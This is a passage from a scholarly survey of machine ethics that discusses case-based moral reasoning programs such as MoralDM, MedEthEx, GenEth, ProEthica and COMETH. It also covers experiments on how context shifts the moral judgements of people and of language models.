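Before any comparison began, hand-written rules determined whether each option broke a prohibition such as the one on killing, how many people it affected, whether it was an action or an omission, and whether it used harm as a means. Each training case also came with the right choice and a justification that listed these same facts. Blass and Forbus are right that the program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. But the program was given every distinction the principle uses, so these results don't mean that it learned the principle from stories.

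The program also rejected any match that implied something known to be false about the new dilemma, so it could fail to answer but could never give a wrong answer. This check probably accounts for much of the program's ability to tell the two bomb cases apart, because the justification for throwing the bomb onto the patio would be false of throwing a person onto it. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary and note that all eight cases concern the same principle.

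If relevance varies with context, a generalization may leave out a rare feature that matters. Suppose the case base held twenty similar stories about promises, and in one of them a threat had forced the promise. The program might combine all twenty, giving the threat a probability of 1/20, which would probably fall below the cutoff. The method would then remove this disabler for being rare, just as it removes the restaurant. Keeping single cases as well might prevent this. In the experiment, however, storing both kinds did not significantly improve on single cases alone with the larger case bases, and it needed the most checking.

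MoralDM can learn any pattern of verdicts that its relations can describe, but it doesn't mark individual features as counting for or against an action. In the patio case, it would return the same answer whether the killing counted less than usual or not at all.

### A principle from four patients

Other researchers have used cases to find a principle and then used the principle to judge new cases. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) does this for one kind of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a doctor or nurse has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

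Their program, MedEthEx, scores each option on three duties from a standard theory of medical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Scores range from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In this dilemma, the refusal can risk no harm, some harm or severe harm. The patient can lose no benefit, a small benefit or a large one by refusing, and the refusal can be fully autonomous or not. The program learned from four of the 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

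| What the patient refuses, and why | Fully autonomous? | Harm risked | Benefit lost | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | Yes | Severe | Large | Accept |
| Medicine for some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | No | None | Small | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | No | Some | Small | Try again |
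| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | No | None | Large | Try again |

The right actions came from the work of the medical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist. Inductive logic programming, a learning method, then searched for conditions that fitted all four cases. The resulting principle, which gives an answer in all 18 cases, is to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and either risks some harm or deprives the patient of a large benefit.

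Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights for the duties, and no such weights would work on their scale. Let *a* be the weight of autonomy and *s* the sum of the other two weights. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic scores 3 points more for autonomy than trying again does, and 4 points less on each of the other duties, so accepting has the higher total only if 3*a* is greater than 4*s*. Trying again with the cancer patient scores 2 points less for autonomy than accepting does, and 2 more on each of the others, so trying again has the higher total only if *s* is greater than *a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

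Fixed weights fail in MedEthEx for a different reason than in the card game. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, weights of 5 for autonomy, 6 for avoiding harm and 4 for doing good would give the right answer in all 18 cases. No change of scale would help with the card game. The only problem in MedEthEx is that the gap between 1 and 2 is far too small to reflect how much a fully autonomous refusal matters, and an atomist can easily accept that.

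Four cases were enough to settle the other fourteen mainly because of an assumption that each duty always counts in the same direction. If the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, then on this assumption she should also accept one that has less serious consequences for him, which settles eight more cases. Similar reasoning from the other three patients settles another four. The program had to go beyond this reasoning in only two cases, in which a refusal that isn't fully autonomous risks harm but doesn't deprive the patient of any other benefit.

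The form of the principle builds in this assumption. Each condition sets a minimum score for a duty, so a higher score can never make an option worse, and MedEthEx could not have found a reversal. It can in a sense represent relevance dropping to zero, since harm and benefit don't affect the verdict when a refusal is fully autonomous. But the verdicts would be the same if harm and benefit still mattered and respect for autonomy outweighed them.

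Context matters mainly at an earlier stage, when someone works out the scores. According to Anderson and colleagues, a fully autonomous decision requires enough understanding, no outside pressure, and no inner constraints such as pain, medication or irrational fears. The man with religious objections meets this standard, but the man who denies his cancer does not. Most people would probably agree about these two, but the principle provides no way to tell a belief that deserves respect from one that a doctor should challenge.

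### GenEth and agreement among ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the Andersons' later program, which partly removes the fixed list of duties. The program starts without any features and acquires them in a dialogue with an ethicist, who enters a case with two possible actions, says which is better, and names the features that matter. If a feature is present in the better action, the program infers a duty to maximize it, and if it is present in the worse one, a duty to minimize it.

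If the ethicist enters two cases with the same description and opposite verdicts, GenEth prompts the ethicist for a difference between them. The ethicist can add a new feature to the list or a finer scale for an old one. The two bomb cases would probably trigger this prompt, because both involve one death and nine lives saved, and the ethicist could then add a feature for using someone as a means. This is a sensible way to find omissions from a record, but it treats every apparent reversal as an incomplete description. The generalist makes the same reply to Dancy's examples, so GenEth cannot be used to test that reply.

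One of the domains was assisted driving, where the question is whether a car should take control from its driver. The six cases involved five features, including staying in lane, avoiding collisions and respecting the driver's autonomy. The car should take over, for example, if the driver keeps drifting out of lane on an empty road, but not if he is speeding to take a passenger to hospital. The principle GenEth drew from these cases is that one action is better than another if it meets any of five conditions.

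The principle fits all six cases but fails on an obvious seventh. Suppose a driver leaves his lane to avoid a child, and the car can take control only by steering him back towards her. One condition favours the action that does more to keep the car in its lane, so taking control is better. Another favours the action that does more to prevent harm to people, so leaving the driver alone is better. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and this one would, but only if someone thinks of it.

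GenEth's developers evaluated it with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's answers with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 questions in four domains, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

This is a good result, but about 60% of the questions were training cases, for which the principle already gave the right answer. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and she agreed with the program every time. Without her, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Disagreement was greatest over whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx had appeared to settle with four cases.

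MedEthEx and GenEth show that a short principle can reproduce expert verdicts in a narrow domain, which a generalist might take as evidence that moral judgement can be reduced to principles. But the Andersons chose domains and cases in which they expected ethicists to agree. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, hold that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists have not reached a consensus. That policy is reasonable for machines, but it excludes many of the cases that particularists care about.

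In both projects, the program derived the principle only after ethicists had judged the cases. Dancy can accept that such principles exist, since he denies only that moral judgement depends on them. A critic could reply that the ethicists were following the principle all along without being able to state it. Neither project can test this, because a principle learned from verdicts will fit those verdicts whatever produced them.

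Still, an explicit principle is easier to examine than a case base that returns only its nearest match. Anyone can read the principle, look for a case like the driver and the child, and trace each condition back to the case that produced it.

### Cases written in ordinary language

The older programs could use a case only after it was written in a special notation, and most relied on people to do this. Blass and Forbus used software to convert the cases, but it worked from simplified text and they still made small changes by hand. Language models can work with ordinary prose, so a record can include details that nobody has listed in advance. In 2023, Feng and colleagues proposed building repositories of such cases to guide how AI systems respond to users, alongside general rules about being helpful or harmless.

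The verdict in their repository is a judgement about what kind of answer would be appropriate. For the question about a game company's legal strategy, the choices were to warn the user about a content violation, decline and recommend a professional, give general advice, give a specific answer that cites the law, or ask for more information. Members of the public would rate each response from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, risk of harm to themselves, and risk of harm to others who asked the same question. They could also edit the cases for clarity.

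One dimension the legal experts had named was what the game's advertisers did with users' data. In the first variation written by the language model GPT-4, the advertisers collect no data, in the second they collect it separately, and in the third they collect it and share it with the company. Different ratings for these three would suggest that the dimension matters.

But the variations also changed other details, such as how specific the question was. The original owner asked only what the company's legal strategy should include, whereas the owner in the first variation asked about data privacy laws, advertising rules and user consent. A rater might prefer a more specific answer simply because the question is more specific. This problem is easy to miss in fluent prose, and it would be unlikely to arise in a table of factors, where one entry can be changed without changing the others.

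Feng and colleagues presented a process and examples of its use, but did not test whether the repository improves an AI system's answers. They suggested that different AI models could use the same repository, because it is separate from the models' training. For this to work, a system has to find the right precedents for a new question.

A common method turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with related meanings have similar lists, and then retrieves the texts with the most similar lists. This resembles the first stage of Blass and Forbus's retrieval, which also compares lists of numbers summarising content. They added a second stage because cases with similar content often differ in moral structure. An embedding may capture some of that structure, but a search using embeddings alone could still retrieve one bomb case for the other, and the similarity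 score wouldn't show why.

ProEthica, developed at Drexel University, tries to combine prose with explicit structure. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, published in 2025, describes a version for engineering ethics that uses decisions from the same board as SIROCCO. It retrieves precedents using embeddings and an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. A language model then writes an analysis, and the program checks it against a standard legal format of facts, issues, rules, analysis and conclusion. In preliminary evaluations on the board's cases, ProEthica could retrieve relevant precedents and produce analyses in line with engineering ethics. It is meant to help professionals judge, not to replace them.

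*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) uses language models to extract nine types of component from the text of a case: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. The program embeds each component separately, so a user can see whether it retrieved a precedent because of a shared principle or because both cases involve, for example, a bridge inspection. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation on the same system, also stresses the order of events and presents the method as one that other professions could adopt.

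This is a reasonable compromise. The nine types are fixed, but the descriptions under each type are not, so a threat that forced a promise could appear as a constraint or an event even if no designer had thought of threats. ProEthica could record a disabler more easily than Truth-Teller or CATO, but it might not treat it as one. It may rate two cases that share an obligation, a role and an action as very similar, even though the threat in one of them cancels the obligation.

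Extraction also leaves much of the first judgement of relevance to a language model, which may omit the detail that matters or put it under different headings in two similar cases. A reader who suspects an omission can still check the original text, which isn't possible for a MedEthEx user who has only three scores for a patient.

Free text therefore avoids a fixed list of features more completely than any of the earlier systems, but it makes retrieval harder to check. In HYPO, a lawyer can point to the shared dimensions that ranked the glue case above the paint case, but a single embedding offers nothing comparable. A language model can write an explanation of why two cases are alike, but that explanation may have little to do with the numbers that produced the match.

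One partial remedy is to change a single detail and repeat the search. If adding the threat from Ann's brother to the story of Ben's promise doesn't change which precedents a system finds, its retrieval is not sensitive to the threat in that case. The test works for any system, without access to its internal calculations. But it checks only one detail at a time, so the person running it must already suspect that the detail matters.

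## Measurements of how people and language models respond to context

Researchers can test people, as well as retrieval systems, by changing one detail at a time. They ask for a moral judgement on each version of a story and compare the answers. They now give such stories to language models too.

### Varying a feature and its context

Such experiments usually have a factorial design, in which the researcher varies two things and tests every combination. To find out whether a card game changes the moral force of a false statement, we could write four short stories in which someone makes a true or false statement, either in ordinary conversation or in a card game that permits bluffing. People would rate each act from 1 (completely wrong) to 9 (completely acceptable). In each context, the effect of the false statement is its average rating minus the average rating of the true one.

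The ratings in this table are invented.

| Context | True statement | False statement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Game, if it attenuates the objection | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Game, if it drops the objection to zero | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Game, if it reverses the objection | 6 | 8 | +2 |

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The interaction here is the effect in the game minus the effect in conversation, and it is 3, 4 or 6 points in the three cases. An experiment could therefore find a large interaction in any of them, and an atomist could accept the one with an effect of −1. To tell the cases apart, we need the effect within each context.

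A drop to zero is the hardest to establish. A small study can easily miss an effect of −0.5, so finding no effect in the game isn't enough unless the study has enough ratings to rule out all but tiny effects. Averages can also mislead. If a quarter of the participants take off 4 points for a bluff and the rest take off nothing, the average effect is −1, which looks like attenuation even though no participant thinks the game attenuates the objection.

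The ends of the scale can produce a false interaction. Suppose the second context is a robbery instead of a game, and people rate the robber's act at 2 even if everything he says is true. A lie can then lower the rating by only one point. The effect shrinks from −4 to −1, as it did with attenuation, even if everyone thinks the lie is as bad as it would be in conversation. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing contexts where ratings stay near the middle of the scale. A reversal is safer evidence, because the end of a scale can shrink the effect on someone's rating to zero but can't reverse it.

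Ratings contain more information than verdicts, so they might distinguish between the several sets of weights that gave the same six verdicts about lies and marked cards. But people rate the whole act, so researchers still have to infer what the falsehood contributes, and that inference depends on how contributions combine. Asking whether the person owes anyone an apology would help to distinguish an outweighed reason from a disabled one.

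Even a clear reversal would show only that people's judgements vary, not that moral reasons do. The participants might be mistaken, and a generalist could still reply that "false statement" leaves out part of the reason. Such experiments can establish whether holism describes well how people judge, which matters to anyone who wants to predict their judgements or train a machine on them.

### What one case does to other judgements

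Philosophers often use a single case to attack a principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether this works on members of the public. Their case, Transplant, involves killing one person and using the organs to save five dying patients. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, but most people also agree, often strongly, that in matters of life and death you should always do whatever it takes to save the most lives.

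Horne and colleagues recruited 195 people online and gave them six short stories to judge. One group's last story was Transplant, and the control group read a story unrelated to morality in its place. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider that ran from 0 to 100. Only 67 people returned about six hours later to rate the principle again. The slider showed no numbers, so that people would find it hard to repeat their first answer from memory.

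Participants who had read Transplant agreed less with the principle. The difference was 0.79 standard deviations immediately after the story and 0.59 six hours later, a medium to large effect by the usual conventions. An earlier study by Horne, Powell and Spino found a difference of 1.10 using another dilemma. Because the change lasted, a passing mood is an unlikely explanation. The dropout rate is a weakness, although participants who returned and those who dropped out did not differ reliably in their first ratings.

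The result gives some support to both stored cases and general rules. When the case and the principle conflicted, people kept their verdict on the case, as a particularist would advise, without anyone pointing out the conflict. But they also held a general principle, which they revised. As evidence that such principles affect verdicts, Horne and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lombrozo in which people's agreement with utilitarian principles predicted their judgements about dilemmas.

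The principle was also easy to refute, because its "always" makes it a total standard, and one counterexample is enough to refute a total standard. Someone could give it up after reading Transplant and still think that saving more lives always counts in favour of an act, so the experiment does not count against Guarini's weak contributory standards. Some participants may have only noticed how much "whatever it takes" could cover, without changing their moral views.

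A case can also affect how people judge other cases. An advertisement against film piracy, for example, shows people stealing a car and a television before saying that downloading a pirated film is stealing. In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) studied this influence with two well-known dilemmas in which a runaway train is about to kill several people. In Switch, a bystander can divert the train onto another track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop the train is to throw a heavy person off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the train but disapprove of throwing the person.

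Several studies had found that people who judge Push first are less likely to approve of diverting the train in Switch, but that judging Switch first makes no difference to Push. Wiegmann and Waldmann's first experiment replicated this asymmetry. A wish to be consistent doesn't explain it, since that wish should affect judgments in either order.

Their explanation starts from the same difference that separates the two bomb cases. In Switch, the death is only a side effect, so people can think about the rescue without the death, or the death without the rescue. In Push, the death is the means of the rescue, so nobody can trace how the rescue happens without including the death. Judging Push draws attention to the killing, which makes it easy to see Switch as a killing too. Judging Switch draws attention to the rescue, but people can't see the rescue in Push apart from the death.

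According to the theory, one dilemma will change people's verdict on another only if two conditions hold. People must be able to consider whatever stands out in the first dilemma, the rescue or the death, by itself in the second, and their usual verdicts on the two must differ substantially. Wiegmann and Waldmann also devised a reversed version of Push, in which a train is about to hit three people whose bodies would stop it before it reached a fourth. Pushing the three off the track saves them but lets the train kill the fourth, so the rescue leads to the death. The theory predicts that this dilemma and Push will not influence each other, whichever comes first, although people's verdicts on them are very different.

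These findings suggest that people judge from remembered cases and, like MoralDM, match them by causal structure. Distance in a similarity space can't produce the asymmetry, but Guarini's suggestion that its direction comes from something else fits the findings quite well, since people are more certain about Push.

The order effect supports holism less than it may seem to. Holists think that killing may count differently in different situations, but here people judge the same situation differently depending on what they have just read. One could reply that Push reveals something about Switch that people had overlooked, as Thomson's violinist is supposed to do for abortion. The verdict on Switch after reading Push would then be the better one, but the experiments can't show whether it is.

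### Sorting scenarios by their verdicts

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, used people's judgements to build COMETH, a system that learns which contexts make an action more or less acceptable. They wrote 300 short scenarios with the help of a language model, 50 for each of six kinds of action: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants, most of them French or Spanish, read 50 scenarios and chose blame, neutral or support for each, so about 17 people judged any one scenario.

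In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. COMETH handles it like this:

1. A language model reduces the scenario to its main action, shooting a stranger, and the program groups it with scenarios about similar actions.
2. The program looks at how people divided over it. Of those who judged the farmer, 17.6% blamed him, 23.5% were neutral and 58.8% supported him, which fits 3, 4 and 10 people out of 17.
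3. It compares these shares with the average shares in each existing cluster of scenarios for that action. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the share for an answer in the new scenario and *q* is its share in the cluster. The closest cluster has shares of 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%, so *D* is about 0.06. This is below the threshold of 0.12, and the farmer joins the cluster. Otherwise he would have started a new one.
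4. When two clusters become nearly alike, the program merges them.
5. A language model lists features that the scenarios in a cluster share and the others lack. The program learns how much weight to give each feature, and can then use the features to place a new scenario and predict the majority's answer.

COMETH predicted the majority's answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when Morlat and colleagues asked the same language models directly for a judgement. This is a very weak baseline, since random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. COMETH had also learned from the survey, whereas the models were given no examples. It would have been fairer to show the models some scenarios together with people's answers. Results for one model, Llama 8B, ranged from 41% to 64% depending on how the request was worded.

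Morlat and colleagues call the clusters moral contexts, but the program forms them from people's answers alone. If people divide in the same way over a farmer who shoots a stranger and a guard who shoots a hostage-taker, the program puts the two scenarios in one cluster, even if people had different reasons. The clusters are levels of acceptability. They confirm that people may accept an action in one situation and condemn it in another, but atomists have always agreed with that. The scenarios don't test holism, because they don't vary a feature and its surroundings independently.

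Dividing lies into supportive and self-interested ones also makes motive part of the action before the program starts, which is the generalist's method of describing a feature more finely. This is sensible for predicting verdicts, but it hides one of the most interesting ways context could change the force of a lie.

COMETH stores people's verdicts and applies them through general features, so it uses both cases and something like rules. The features are the weaker part. In the paper's example, the record for the farmer includes "armed attacker", although the scenario mentions only a stranger walking towards a barn. If "armed attacker" refers to the farmer, it means nearly the opposite of what a reader would expect.

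### Changes that may matter to a language model

Holists and nearly everyone else agree that a good judge should respond when a relevant detail changes and ignore changes to irrelevant ones. A test that only counts how often a model changes its verdict therefore can't distinguish good judgement from error.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, looked at changes that psychologists have found to affect people. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added up to three kinds of variation to each dilemma:

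- The consequences variation spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance that it prevents greater loss of life.
- The emotional variation describes the suffering vividly, for instance with terrified screams.
- The relationship variation turns strangers into people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages become your family.

They put the dilemmas to 22 language models, asking about each version 60 times and varying the wording and order of the options. On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them chose to break it more often after each kind of change, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect, followed by emotion and then relationship.

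For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas. They also moved towards breaking the rule, but in the opposite order: by 12.2 points for relationship, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. Models that agreed more with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond more like them to the changes. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%, yet OpenHermes's shifts in response to the emotional changes correlated more strongly with people's (0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o Mini). With so few dilemmas, these correlations are very imprecise, and the gap between them could easily be chance.

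The three changes may not all be morally relevant. Many people think you may do more for your family than for strangers, but a strict utilitarian disagrees. A vivid description of screams may give us information about how bad the suffering is, or it may only make us feel worse about suffering we already knew of. The consequences variation is the most puzzling, because Sauter and Schirmer meant to make the outcomes explicit without changing them. If it was already clear that killing the gang leader would save lives, a model that changes its answer when this is restated is responding to emphasis.

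The shifts also don't show that any feature changes its valence. If being someone's father is a reason to rescue her, atomists and holists alike would expect adding that fact to make a rescue more attractive. A better test would vary both the relationship and the situation. If a passer-by at a fire learns that the trapped girl is his daughter, that counts in favour of going in, but if an official awarding a contract learns that one of the bidders is his daughter, that counts against choosing her, or at least against his making the choice. These experiments can't detect whether a model is insensitive to this difference and treats the relationship as a plus in both cases. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that changing one thing at a time prevents them from studying interactions.

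They also found a way to raise or lower the sensitivity in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. For many dilemmas, they recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) with and without the added context, then averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's activations made it more inclined to break rules when it read the added context, and subtracting the average made it less inclined. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

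This goes further than Guarini's study of his network's hidden units because it tests the effect of changing the internal numbers. It suggests that an added relationship, for example, shifts those numbers in roughly the same direction across many dilemmas, much as an implicit contributory standard would. But the average excluded every dilemma in which the added context made the model less willing to break the rule, so it left out any reversals.

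### Changes that should not matter

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether the way a conflict is described affects a language model's verdict. They took 2,939 stories from a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four language models from 2024 and 2025 decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model then rewrote the stories, and the four judged them again. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all of them kept the original central conflict.

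| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed | Is the change relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trivial detail | The weather | 7.5% | No |
| The point of view | "I" becomes "the main person" | 24.3% | Probably not |
| A persuasive remark | "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.8% | Sometimes |
| The order of the answer | Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | No |
| The place of the instructions | In a separate system message | 22.5% | No |
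| The form of the question | No instructions, just the story | 55.0% | No |

Models sometimes give different answers to the same text. On average, three runs on the original text did not all agree for 8.3% of the stories, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after trivial edits is mostly noise. This slightly overstates the role of noise, and trivial details such as the weather probably do affect a few verdicts. Noise alone should change fewer than 8.3% of verdicts, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from the majority of three. For GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, trivial edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, although its repeated runs disagreed on only 3.9% of stories.

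The effect of point of view is much larger, but not all of it is error. A reader may reasonably trust an outside account more than one from someone in the quarrel. The rewriting also removed the forum's own vocabulary, so the narrator asked "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's ruder question. Someone can behave unpleasantly without being at fault, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct answers to a slightly different question.

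Persuasive remarks are also a mixture. A narrator's admission that he has reacted this way before is new evidence about him, but we learn very little if he merely says that he did nothing wrong. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when he ended by asking whether he had done anything wrong, but three blamed him when he ended by declaring that he had not. Across all the stories, such self-justification made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. People often react to it in the same way, but it is hard to see how the remark could make the man's earlier advice about the tea any worse.

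The form of the question is the clearest source of error, because it adds nothing to the story. When the models received a story without instructions, they often gave sympathetic advice, and the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Even among models that reason at length before answering, changes in the form of the question still altered 19.4% of verdicts.

The verdicts that changed most easily were mostly in unclear cases. When a model at first blamed no one, changes to the story altered its verdict 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it blamed the other party. Holism is most often disputed over unclear cases, so this instability makes it harder to use a model's verdicts as evidence about context. If an experimenter adds a threat to a story and the verdict changes, the cause may be the threat or just the extra sentence. Testing another version with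 a harmless sentence of the same length would show how often added text alone changes the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their experiment lacked such a control, though they did average over different ways of asking the question.

### Picking out the relevant features

A model could give an unstable verdict and still identify the morally relevant features of a case. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested that ability separately in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added noise around the cases, such as an unrelated emotional story, an old chat about something else, or extra details, and asked again.

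Some of the extra details could matter morally in other circumstances but not in the case being judged. They are close to what a holist means by a feature whose moral weight is zero in a particular case, which makes them particularly good distractions. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases and almost always agreed that the additions were irrelevant.

To compare the lists, Kilov and colleagues turned each feature into an embedding and found its closest match in the other list. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 for the eight models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Lists for two unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but Kilov and colleagues conclude that the moral content stayed much the same. A far smaller model did much worse, and its lists were sometimes no more alike than lists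 for unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect a serious failure.

The average similarity is less likely to detect a small but important change. Suppose a model lists five features of Ben's forced promise, and after some noise it repeats four of them word for word but omits the threat, the one feature that changes what Ben owes. If the closest match for the threat has a similarity of 0.6, the average is (4 × 1 + 0.6)/5 = 0.92, which is higher than any of the models' averages.

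Kilov and colleagues point out that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. A model that answered every question with "harm, fairness and honesty", whatever the details of the case, would be perfectly stable but not morally sensitive. A list also doesn't show whether the model treats each feature as a reason, an enabler or a disabler. For evidence that models do well on clean cases, they rely on earlier comparisons with people.

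These results seem more encouraging than the fragile verdicts on the forum stories. The difference may arise because the models were newer, and because similarity of meaning is an easier standard to meet than an identical verdict. Models may also identify the same features each time but weigh them differently. An experiment could test this by collecting both feature lists and verdicts for the same changed stories.

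Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, designed an explicitly particularist test. They argue that no specific rule, such as "do not lie", holds in every situation, so an artificial moral assistant should start from abstract values such as loyalty or fairness. It should then work out what a value requires in each situation and check whether the likely consequences of each action fit. Loyalty might require keeping a friend's secret in one situation and telling his wife in another. The open models they tested varied considerably in performance and had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation or interpretation instead of deducing a conclusion.

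This framework is only partly particularist. The requirements change with the situation, but the assistant gets a fixed list of values to interpret, whereas Dancy thinks that even honesty can sometimes make an act worse. Still, the test examines how a model gets from a situation to a reason, which can't be seen from a verdict alone.

All these tests require someone to decide beforehand what is relevant. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that researchers have no general method for identifying the morally relevant features of a situation. One existing technique prompts a model to extract important information from several versions of a scenario. They say it works in controlled settings but does not carry over to new situations. Evaluations can therefore test only for features that their designers thought of. The legal experts who named dimensions for a case repository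 faced the same limit.

Kierans and colleagues distinguish between predicting the judgements a population would make and deriving a judgement from a moral theory. They suggest that better formal descriptions of moral theories would help identify relevant features, because many theories specify what is relevant. This is a reasonable plan for a utilitarian theory, which tells us to look for effects on people's welfare. A particularist would object that no theory could list in advance everything that might matter, so the plan assumes what is in dispute. But a particularist who wants to test whether a machine can notice relevant features still has to choose the test cases, and so far the only method available is to ask people who seem good at noticing such features.
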